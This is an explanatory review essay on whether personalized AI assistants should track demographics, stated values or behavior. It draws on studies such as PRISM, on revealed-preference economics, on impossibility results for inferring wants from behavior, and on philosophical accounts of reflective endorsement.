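# Demographics, Stated Values or Behavior: What Should Personalized AI Track?

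## Three things a personalized system could track

Personalization means changing a system's output according to who is using it. Social media feeds have for years ranked the same posts differently for each reader. Assistants built on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) can now give two people different answers to the same request. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes personalization as a loop in which the system gathers data about a user, builds a representation of that user's preferences, acts on it, and refines it with whatever the user does next. This loop works equally well with very different ideas of what a preference is. A designer can fit the answers to the groups a person belongs to, the values the person states, or the preferences the person's behavior suggests.

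Suppose a user named Ruth is 68, and people her age tend to like formal answers. In her assistant's settings, she has written that she wants short answers, but when she rates several answers, she gives the long ones her top marks. Her age is little help in choosing a length, since formal prose can be long or short. Her instruction and her ratings conflict, and the assistant has to decide how long to make its next answer.

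Ruth is invented, but real data include people like her. The PRISM dataset, collected in late 2023, records what about 1,500 people from 75 countries said they wanted from an AI and how they then rated answers from 21 language models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the two in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. Of the twelve features they measured, length was the most strongly linked to ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. Length raised ratings less among participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback, so the requests did help predict ratings. Even so, the estimates imply that someone who asked for shorter answers in half of her other conversations would still, on average, have rated longer answers higher. This result is rough because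 the coding rules caught only about a fifth of such requests.

Demographics are memberships in groups defined by traits such as age, gender, nationality, religion or party. Stated values are what people say matters to them, or how they say they want to be treated, whether in a survey, an instruction or free text. The term covers both a score on a values questionnaire and Ruth's one line about length, but the two can give different results. In PRISM, the relative importance participants gave to broad qualities such as factuality and creativity had no detectable relationship to how much they rewarded length, while plain requests about length did. Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from what a person does.

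### Target and signal

Any of these can be the target, which is what the designer wants the system to serve, or a signal, which is data the designer uses to estimate the target. The difference matters when better information becomes available. Suppose a designer gives the assistant Ruth's age as an easily obtained clue to her taste, and Ruth then writes that formal prose annoys her. Her age is no longer a useful clue, so the designer should drop it. A designer who thinks the assistant ought to address 68-year-olds as 68-year-olds generally expect would not have that reason to drop her age.

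Researchers often use demographics as a signal. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants to talk to several models. For some of them, one model's instructions included the participant's age, gender and employment status, to test how much of a person's taste a model can guess from such facts. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) also use age, gender, party and ethnicity as a stand-in for their real target, the individual's values.

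But a group can become the target without anyone choosing it. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines what models do when a user's stated preference conflicts with a country's norms. On average, models allowed the preference in about a quarter of cases, and they allowed strong preferences (23.5 percent) no more often than low-stakes ones (24.4 percent). *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) documents a less obvious case. Demographic profiles brought five of seven models closer to the group average, but statistical tests attributed the gain to answers clustering around the group's center, not to a better picture of the individuals in it. A designer who meant the profile as a signal and checked only the average would conclude that it had worked.

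Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, give a moral reason to resist that drift. People don't choose their country of birth but can at least partly choose their values, so it may be easier to justify representing someone by values they endorse than by a group they didn't choose. The argument is strongest for age and nationality and weaker for religion or party, which many people do choose. Sorensen and colleagues still see reason to collect demographics, to check whether a system serves some groups worse than others.

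People can object to a signal even when they agree on the target. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found six ways of personalizing an assistant. Methods that use what people deliberately say or rate averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from data such as demographics and chat history.

### Two kinds of behavior, and a profile that reads like a statement

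"Behavior" covers two different things. Choice data consists of deliberate choices between options and deliberate ratings of them. Engagement is behavior that the person does not intend as a judgment, such as clicks, time spent and messages sent. Researchers call both "revealed," so a reader who moves between fields can easily confuse them. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), an economics paper, uses "revealed preference" for people's picks between lotteries with real money at stake. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) uses it for young adults' engagement with social media posts, and starts from the observation that people engage with many things they do not endorse. A finding that revealed preferences are the better guide to lottery choices therefore has no bearing on feeds until someone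 shows that picking a lottery and lingering on a post measure the same thing.

People's deliberate judgments and their engagement probably often favor different models. Kirk and colleagues recorded which of four models ranked first for each participant on several measures. Ratings and the subscription price participants said they would pay, both deliberate judgments, matched on the top model 72 percent of the time. Deliberate judgments and engagement (which model the participant wrote to first, how much they typed) matched only about 30 to 39 percent of the time. Random picks would match 25 percent of the time.

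Stated values and behavior sometimes overlap. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes users who deliberately manage their clicks and similar behavior to steer what a platform recommends. Those clicks express a judgment, but they look the same in a log as idle ones. Systems also tend to count engagement as approval, whereas a rating can express dislike.

Inferred value profiles can also cause confusion because they describe a person's values but come entirely from behavior. Sorensen and colleagues gave a language model some of a person's past ratings and asked it for a bulleted list of values the person may hold, telling it that speculation was fine. Profiles for PRISM participants contained lines such as "Appreciates simplicity" and "Appreciates nuanced and comprehensive answers." Ruth's ratings would probably lead the model to write the line about comprehensive answers, though her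 own words fit the one about simplicity. Sorensen and colleagues call the profiles guesses and warn that several sets of values could explain the same ratings.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a value profile based entirely on self-report, from a questionnaire. Respondents read 57 short descriptions of people and rate, from 1 to 6, how much each person resembles them. Averaging the ratings gives a score on each of 19 values in a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and subtracting the respondent's own overall average turns the scores into priorities. An inferred profile can also become a statement of Ruth's values if she reads it, corrects it and approves the result, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest giving people that chance.

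### Gabriel's list

Much of the later work takes its list of possible targets from Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguished six things an AI system might align with and raised difficulties for each.

| Target | What the system does | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literal obedience can miss the point, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold |
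| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the instruction | People can intend something foolish, misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behavior suggests she prefers | People choose things that hurt them, and people with few opportunities learn to want less |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Someone has to correct the preferences on record, and a well-informed person can still want to do harm |
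| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for her | What benefits one person can wrong another |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Someone has to pick the values, and reasonable people disagree |

Behavior fits the list most easily, under revealed preferences, although engagement belongs there less clearly than choice data does. Demographics are not on the list, which makes sense because being 68 is a fact about Ruth rather than something she wants or something good for her. Her age can still help a system estimate any of the six items. A demographic group can become part of the target only through the last row, where "society" may define the values and a designer may take "society" to mean Ruth's country or generation.

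Stated values fall into several rows. Ruth's line about short answers is an instruction, but her intention may be different. If she meant "no padding," a long answer without padding would satisfy her, and the conflict with her ratings would shrink or vanish. Kim and colleagues place stated preferences higher up, as proxies for what people would choose after careful thought, close to Gabriel's informed preferences, interests and values. That is plausible for someone who has just spent an hour designing an ideal feed, but less plausible for someone who typed a sentence on a settings page in ten seconds.

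Researchers also define "values" differently. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's account of values is too vague to use, and proposes defining them as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. Ruth's wish for brevity hardly counts under that definition, since she presumably wants short answers to save time. Schwartz's values describe what motivates a person, including power and status, not what anyone morally ought to do.

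*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that researchers still use values, goals and preferences interchangeably as targets for alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that developers rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want, but reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

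### Adapting a model to one person

The simplest method is to put text about the user into the prompt, the written input to the model. That text can be anything expressible in words, such as "The user is 68," "Keep answers short," or a summary of past ratings. More text is not always better. Poole and Jahanbakhsh include only the values relevant to the question. For each value, they multiply the user's priority score by a relevance mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. They then instruct the model to emphasize the two values with the highest products and to play down relevant values that the user ranks below her own average.

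Stored memory extends this across conversations. The system keeps notes or past exchanges, looks up those that seem relevant to a new request, and uses them as context for the answer. Xu and colleagues point out that explicit preferences are informative but sparse, so developers often use implicit ones instead. A memory can therefore mix what Ruth said with what the system concluded about her, unless its designers keep the two separate.

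Fine-tuning adjusts the numerical weights that determine a model's answers. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior. Training on everyone's ratings together produces a pooled model, which has no information about the individual user. To personalize it, Kirk and colleagues also learned ten "soft tokens" for each participant. These are lists of numbers placed before the request, which the model processes as if they were words. Each person's tokens are a weighted mixture of components that all users share, so the model can use what it has learned from other people. New users get a generic set of tokens.

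The choice among these methods affects what a system tracks. A prompt can include any signal that someone can put into words, whereas this kind of fine-tuning needs comparisons and so favors data about choices. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes the general point that the learning technique determines which item on Gabriel's list a system serves. Inferring goals directly from behavior serves revealed preferences, while a technique that tries to remove the person's biases aims to serve informed preferences. An engineer can therefore decide what a system tracks while believing they are only choosing a method.

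### Reflective endorsement and the yardstick

Reflective endorsement is the approval that a person gives, or would give, after informed and unhurried consideration. Ruth can use it to judge all three candidates by looking back on her age group's habits, her own instruction and her own ratings and asking which she wants her assistant to follow. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) describes a similar idea, "considered preferences," which are the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Anyone who has regretted an evening of scrolling is familiar with an everyday version of this reflection, but philosophers dispute how much reflection is enough and whether its results deserve authority.

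Few studies measure endorsement directly. Each chooses a standard for scoring signals, and that choice can determine in advance which signal wins. For example, Ruth's brief assistant does well when scored against her stated wishes but fails when scored against her ratings. Poole and Jahanbakhsh score an answer by how closely the values it expresses follow the order of priorities in the user's questionnaire. On that measure, where 1 is a perfect match, a model with no personal information reached 0.131, one with the user's demographics 0.133, and one with the selected values 0.372. Demographics were almost useless for reproducing a questionnaire profile. The measure doesn't show whether users would have liked the better-matched answers more, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh say that predicting users' choices was not their goal.

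Ellis and Huang use a held-out judgment, a real choice that the model never sees and has to predict. Their subjects chose between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then chose between new lotteries. The subjects did not know that these later choices would serve as the benchmark, so that they wouldn't adjust them to fit the instructions. This is a fair test of prediction, but it treats the later choice as correct whatever the reason for it, so an agent that reproduces a mistake the subject makes twice is counted as correct.

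## Theory: what a person's choices can reveal

When Ellis and Huang scored an AI agent against people's later choices, they followed a tradition that goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. Earlier economists had explained purchases by supposing that people maximize utility, an inner satisfaction that nobody could observe. In 1938 Samuelson proposed a theory of demand that needed only prices and purchases. In his theory, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she bought.

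The theory requires shoppers to be consistent. Its central condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who buys bundle A when she could afford B never buys B when she could afford A. Suppose A is four coffees and two sandwiches, and B is two coffees and four sandwiches. In the first week a coffee costs $2 and a sandwich $1, so A costs $10 and B costs $8. Ruth has $10 and buys A. In the second week the prices swap, so A costs $8 and B costs $10. If Ruth now spends her $10 on B, she violates the axiom, because she could have bought A. If coffee had instead risen to $3 and sandwiches had stayed at $1, A would have cost $14, which she couldn't afford, so buying B would have been consistent.

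Later economists showed how to construct a utility function from purchases that meet a stricter version of this condition. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, point out that economists then nearly always assume the preferences they have recovered represent the person's true interests. Consistency doesn't justify that assumption, because someone who eats a whole bag of chips every evening and regrets it every morning also meets the condition.

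### Commitments and beliefs

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that people often act out of commitment, such as a duty or a rule of good manners, and not only to get what they would most enjoy. In one of his examples, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would take one if there were two. An observer who records only what she takes would see her choose nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, which breaks the consistency condition. Yet she would like an apple in both cases, and her manners don't change.

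The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that people choose among options as they understand them, so an observer can infer a preference from a choice only by assuming something about what the person believed. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a simulated diner who takes a roundabout route and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. She may have been avoiding a donut shop on the direct route, or heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it had closed. Similarly, if Ruth rates long answers highly because she thinks they are more accurate, her ratings reveal a preference for accuracy, which an assistant will not satisfy by padding its answers.

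### The logit rule

People also choose differently on different occasions for no apparent reason, so researchers usually treat choices as noisy. The most common way to do this is the logit rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the utilities of the two options. When they are equal, the person picks A half the time. If uA is higher by 1, that rises to 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, to 95 percent. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and computer scientists arrived at this rule separately. The computer scientists were working on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behavior. Fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected answers usually uses the same formula.

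The method can work well at large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to learn how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The project improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Routes are probably an easy case, since few people are tempted to take a route they later regret.

Ruth's case is harder. Suppose she sees a long and a short answer side by side many times and picks the long one 73 percent of the time. Applying the choice rule in reverse, we would infer that she values the long answer more by 1 unit of utility. But she might value the short answer more by 1 on reflection, while long answers look impressive at a glance, which adds a pull of 2 at the moment of choice. The total is still −1 + 2 = 1, so she would again pick the long answer 73 percent of the time. Both explanations predict her choices equally well,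 but the assistant should give her long answers if the first is right and short answers if the second is. If the designer could remove the momentary pull, Ruth would pick the long answer only 27 percent of the time under the second explanation. To run that test, though, the designer must already know what the pull is and have decided that it is a distortion rather than part of what Ruth likes.

### Why behavior can't separate wants from mistakes

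In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a general version of this problem exists. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function specifies how much she values each action in each situation. The planner, which includes all her biases, turns those values into actions. They suppose that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so collecting more data can't help. The observer has to work out both the reward function and the planner from this behavior.

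Many splits fit. If Ruth always picks the long answer, at least three explanations match everything she does:

| Planner | What Ruth wants | How she chooses | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Long answers | She picks what she wants most | Long answers |
| Anti-rational | Short answers | She picks what she wants least | Short answers |
| Indifferent | Neither | She follows a fixed habit, whatever she wants | Either |

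The anti-rational account works because its two reversals cancel out. A person who pursues the opposite of her wants, and whose wants are the opposite of what they seem, acts just like a rational person. The indifferent planner is a bigger problem because it produces the same behavior whatever the person wants. An observer can pair it with any reward function, so behavior alone rules none of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever an assistant does, its shortfall will be at least half the worst possible shortfall under some reward function it can't rule out.

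Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the anti-rational Ruth. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any planner and reward that fit Ruth's behavior are enough to reproduce it, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. The odd explanations come close to that minimum. One of them takes the behavior, assigns a reward of 1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that chooses whatever is rewarded. This is the most literal form of revealed preference, because it counts every slip as something she wanted. Reversing both the planner and the reward in an explanation takes only a few more symbols, so every sensible explanation has an opposite that is about as simple.

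The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted has to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a contrived one. Their basic result, that any reward function fits any behavior, doesn't depend on the choice of language.

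Still, people guess what others want all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake.

### Three ways to supply what is missing

Evans and colleagues build particular biases into their model. Their simulated people can hold false beliefs and give in to temptation. A person prone to temptation would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both payments were delayed by a month. The model captures this by dividing the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means a stronger bias toward the present. It then estimates the person's tastes, beliefs and k together from her observed actions.

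In one example from Evans and colleagues, a diner goes to a donut shop twice and to a vegetarian cafe once. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers donuts. Their model gives a 59 percent probability that she prefers the cafe, because someone who sets out for the cafe may give in when she passes the donuts. That is only slightly better than chance, although the figure rises if the researchers assume less random noise. They compared the model's inferences with the judgments of human onlookers. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the diner favor the cafe rated temptation as the best explanation of her stop for donuts. Because the diner is fictional, this shows that the model interprets such a scene roughly as people do, but not that either interpretation would be right about a real person.

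*MindZero* (2026) aims to infer a user's beliefs and goals while she is still acting, so that an assistant can step in and help. It also explains that the exact calculation is often infeasible because the possible goals are unlimited and checking each one means simulating how the user would plan if she had it.

This approach depends on knowing which biases to include. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. If a machine's model of her includes only temptation, it might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and then try to help by deleting her draft so that she can do it again.

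Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the biases from data. They simulated people moving around small grids in search of rewards, some of them shortsighted, some overconfident and some easily tempted, and trained a neural network to imitate how these people plan. Because they had placed the rewards themselves, they could measure how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred wants. The planner collected 67 percent on average when the wants were inferred by assuming that everyone was perfectly rational, and 80 percent when they were inferred by assuming the noisy rationality of the logit rule. When the biases were learned, it collected 86 percent if the network started out close to rational, and 90 percent if the researchers supplied the true rewards for some of the grids.

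Without either kind of help, the same method earned under 3 percent of the reward, yet it was the best at predicting behavior. For perfectly rational simulated people, it predicted 72 percent of their moves on new grids, compared with 64 percent for the version that started out close to rational. So a system can get better at predicting what people do while learning almost nothing about what they want. Any study that scores a signal only by how well it predicts held-out choices could miss this. The learned planners also recovered less of the reward for those rational people, about 87 percent compared with 98 percent for an exact planner.

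Both methods rest on normative assumptions, either about which biases people have or about how close to rational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest studying such assumptions openly, and sketch how some might come from the way a person reaches a decision. Suppose Alice is playing poker with Bob, holds a strong hand, and calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think he has the better hand because he is playing confidently. She makes the same call in both cases, but through different reasoning. An observer who could look inside her head would still have to assume that the parts that seem to represent cards and confidence really do.

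Asking Alice about her values is sensible, but her answer is one more piece of behavior, and it helps only if the observer assumes that she is honest and understands her own values. Those assumptions are often safer than assuming she never makes mistakes, which is the best theoretical reason to collect stated values even when a system already has years of someone's clicks.

### When more engagement means less welfare

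*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies the problem to feeds. It compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of chips and refills it, while the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. The company in the paper's model wants its users to be happy, but fails to make them happy because it can only see how long they stay.

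The user in the model has two sides. System 1 is impulsive, and after each item in the feed it makes her continue to the next with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. System 2 is reflective. While it is interested, it gets an average value v from each item and stays interested afterward with probability q. Each item also takes up time that would be worth W to her if spent elsewhere. System 2 decides whether to open the app, and it correctly predicts how system 1 will behave.

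A visit then has two phases. System 2's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to her. Once that interest ends, system 1 keeps her there for a further p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring her nothing and cost W each. Adding the two phases gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If welfare would come out negative, she stays away and the session length is zero. With W = 1 and v = 1.6, the formulas give these results:

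| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |

A company that saw visits grow from 5 items to 8 could not tell from that alone whether it had raised the user's welfare by more than half or reduced it to zero. In the second case, she would quit if the feed became any more moreish. The company's data would show engagement climbing steadily and then dropping to nothing, as when a heavy user suddenly deletes an account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the feed that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare.

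Moreish content isn't always bad for her, because content that grips people may also be better. Suppose that in the same example v rises with p, from 1.6 when p is 0 toward 2.4 as p approaches 1. Welfare then climbs from 3 to a peak of 4 at p = 0.5, and falls after that, reaching zero at about p = 0.87. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her welfare only up to p = 0.5.

In the model, the content that maximizes engagement can differ from the content that maximizes welfare for only two reasons. The more engaging content may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving her less value per item, like a series of instructional videos on something that one short video could explain. If no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare.

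A company can find out which situation it is in by asking people. If satisfaction surveys show that the longest visits leave users worse off, the feed is probably too moreish. The company can also ask people how long they want to stay and compare that with how long they actually stay. But making that gap the target would be a mistake, because someone who never opens the app spends no unwanted time on it.

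Experiments with real feeds have since supported the model's basic prediction that higher engagement doesn't always mean higher welfare. The model assumes that system 2's wishes are the user's real ones. It also assumes that her tastes are fixed, so it doesn't cover systems that change what people want.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, extend the argument to nearly every algorithm trained on human behavior. They compare behavioral data to sonar. A submarine commander needs physics to convert the time a sound takes to return into a distance. Inferring a preference from a click likewise requires a psychological theory, even though clicks seem easier to interpret than echoes. Without that theory, more data only improves the prediction of clicks. The problem also affects algorithms trained on experts' decisions. Radiologists may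 make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift, so an algorithm trained to predict their diagnoses learns their fatigue-related errors along with their skill.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main evidence comes from an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. In the United States, the main feed ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users and higher for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. In a survey, users said they valued posts from both groups about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which draw on more deliberate choices, did not show this pattern, and in a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the feed had picked up people's automatic reactions. This comparison relies on what users said, and people may exaggerate their even-handedness when a researcher asks about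 race or religion. However, that wouldn't explain why the friend suggestions did not show the same pattern.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviors that take more and less thought. Someone who clicks on a kind of post but never finishes reading it may not like it much. Giving more weight to the thoughtful behaviors would reduce the bias but not remove it, because even those are partly automatic. They also suggest using small surveys to learn how behavior relates to preferences, and applying the results to similar people. In their example, a kitchen that restocks itself might learn that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind less. Demographics would then be used to judge how far to trust someone's behavior, rather than to guess her tastes. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that most of the methods for this do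 not exist yet.

### Which choices to trust

Beshears and colleagues take some choices at face value, such as a ten-year-old's pick of chocolate over vanilla ice cream. They are warier when the person chose passively, the decision was complex, the person had little experience of its consequences, someone was marketing to them, or the costs and benefits come at different times.

Most of their evidence concerns retirement savings. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for the savings plan, 25 to 43 percent had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, 86 to 96 percent were in the plan. Since the default changed participation this much, most of these employees can't have had a strong preference about joining. Participation also drops by about two percentage points for every ten extra funds on offer. Some funds that track the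 same stock index charge ten times as much as others, partly because of marketing. Experience helps little, because few people retire more than once.

A person can have opposite preferences depending on when she is asked. Suppose an investment takes away 4 units of utility and returns 6 a period later, and she counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. Asked well in advance, she weighs a loss of 2 against a gain of 3 and agrees to invest. When the day comes, the loss counts in full, so she weighs 4 against 3 and refuses.

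By these standards, leaving an assistant on its default settings reveals very little. An evening of autoplay videos is also doubtful evidence, since much of the watching is passive and the regret comes later. Ratings are better evidence because Ruth gives them actively and compares only a few answers, though she may rate advice before she finds out whether it works. Theory therefore gives some reason to trust choice data over engagement.

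Beshears and colleagues describe several ways to get from people's behavior to their true interests, including asking them and requiring them to make an active choice. The most formal method is to estimate a model of behavior, including biases, and then apply explicit axioms about which of the estimated preferences to respect. For example, an economist might accept a person's attitude to risk but reject her impatience. These axioms play the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, and they can't be derived from the data.

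Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare without any theory of what people truly want. They separate the options from the conditions of choice, such as the default, the labels or the moment of choosing, which can affect behavior but should not affect anyone's view of what is best. To decide whether a feature belongs to the option or to the conditions, they imagine handing the decision to someone else. A car's color stays the same whoever chooses the car, so it belongs to the option. Ruth's hurry is no longer part of the decision if someone else, such as an assistant, makes it for her, so it is a condition of choice.

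An analyst may then discard choices that are a poor guide, such as ones a person makes when someone has confused or manipulated her. Among the remaining choices, option x beats option y if she never picks y when x is available. The resulting ranking never contradicts a choice the analyst kept, and it agrees with ordinary revealed preference when her choices are consistent. When they conflict, the rule often can't rank the options. Suppose Ruth picks long answers when she compares them and short ones when she fills in her settings. If both choices count, the rule can't rank the two lengths. Short answers win if the analyst discards the comparisons, and long ones win if the analyst discards the settings.

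Bernheim and Rangel discuss the same dilemma for someone who changes her mind as a reward gets closer. Some people would trust her earlier choice, because she made it free of temptation. Others would trust the later one, because they think people only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that we cannot tell which view is right from patterns of choice alone.

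## Theory: what it means to endorse something on reflection

If patterns of choice don't show whether Ruth's settings or her ratings should count, an obvious next step is to let Ruth decide after thinking it over. Philosophers disagree about what that thinking must involve and whether the judge should be Ruth as she is now, a better-informed version of her, or someone else who sorts through her preferences for her.

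### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt cares most about second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves us to act. In his example, described in lecture notes from Pomona College, a doctor wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients. He doesn't want the craving to move him to take the drug, so his desire to have it is not a second-order volition.

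Frankfurt then compares two addicts. One takes the drug but wishes his craving did not move him. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, takes it and has no view about which of his desires should move him. The two may behave identically. Two people who spend every evening on the same feed may differ in the same way, and a log of what they watched shows which desire they acted on but not whether they wanted that desire to move them.

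This also means that sometimes there is no endorsement to find. Ruth may have firm views about her evening scrolling but none about the length of her assistant's answers. If so, a researcher who asks her about length would prompt her to form a view rather than record an existing one.

The notes from Pomona College raise two questions about second-order desires. One is why we should stop at the second order, since a person could also have views about those desires. The other is whether second-order desires are always what someone really wants. A woman whose parents taught her that rest is laziness may wish she didn't want to rest, yet her desire to rest may be the healthier one. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles focused on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of these desires rather than others. That avoids an endless series of higher-order desires, but someone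 can identify wholeheartedly with a desire while being badly misinformed.

### The fully informed adviser

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) defines a person's good in a way that corrects for misinformation. He compares a person, A, with A+, the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination and no faults in his reasoning about means and ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's position.

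Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travelers often can't detect in themselves, and that milk would make it worse. He would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, however unappealing Lonnie finds them. Tad, another traveler in the same condition, happens to want clear liquids. He drinks them and recovers, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton takes this as a sign that being good for someone is a real property that can explain what happens to people.

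The wording matters because A+ has different needs from A. A+ already has all the information, so he wants no more for himself, but he may well want A to seek some. Ruth-Plus would know whether long answers are more accurate, as Ruth may assume, and how tired Ruth is when she reads them. If the extra paragraphs add nothing, Ruth-Plus would want Ruth to want the short version.

Railton accepts that, on this account, unappealing things might be good for some people because of how those people are made. He would rather criticize such things as immoral or ugly than deny that they are good for those people.

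### Laundering

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, asks which preferences a government should count when it makes policy. A government can block bad outcomes at the end of the process, as constitutional rights do, or it can refuse to count certain preferences in the first place, which Goodin calls laundering. A social media platform would block an outcome if it banned certain posts, and it would launder a user's preferences if it ignored the clicks she wishes she hadn't made.

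Laundering preferences seems to permit overruling people, so Goodin looks for ways to justify it by their own preferences. First, people's choices can misrepresent their preferences, for instance when they chose without full information or wanted to avoid responsibility. Second, people have preferences about their preferences, as Frankfurt said. Third, people may agree to give up their meddlesome wishes about others if everyone else does the same.

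In a companion chapter, *Liberalism and the best-judge principle*, Goodin applies this to smoking. The World Health Organization defines addiction in terms of trying to stop and being unable to. Goodin argues that failed attempts to quit are better evidence of what smokers want than the cigarettes they keep buying. A feed could likewise treat deleting and reinstalling its app as a failed attempt to quit, although people also delete apps to free up storage.

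Goodin holds that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but less so when a choice involves probabilities, the distant future or adaptive preferences. He thinks public officials can judge better in those cases because they have no personal stake and voters can remove them. Neither reason applies to a company that earns money from the time its users spend, so his argument does much less to justify such a company laundering preferences than a government doing so.

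### Could one adviser know every life?

The best-known objection to Railton's adviser is that no one could know as much as she would have to. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that comparing lives requires knowing what each is like from the inside, and that no single person could know this for all the lives open to her, because experiencing some lives depends on not knowing the others. Someone who has lived in a large city, for example, can't find out what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community and know nothing else. Even if the adviser lived each life in turn, lost her memory in between, and got all the memories back at the end, she would still have to judge the lives from some standpoint, and each life would give her different standards.

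Connie Rosati made a related case in 1995 and added a second objection. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Ruth-Plus, having learned everything, might be so different from Ruth that Ruth has no reason to care what Ruth-Plus wants. Rosati also objects that the account identifies a person with her current motivations, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that those ideals are among her motivations. If Ruth wants to become a more patient reader, her adviser has to start from that wish too. This reply helps explain why Ruth should listen to her adviser, but it doesn't solve the problem of knowing every life.

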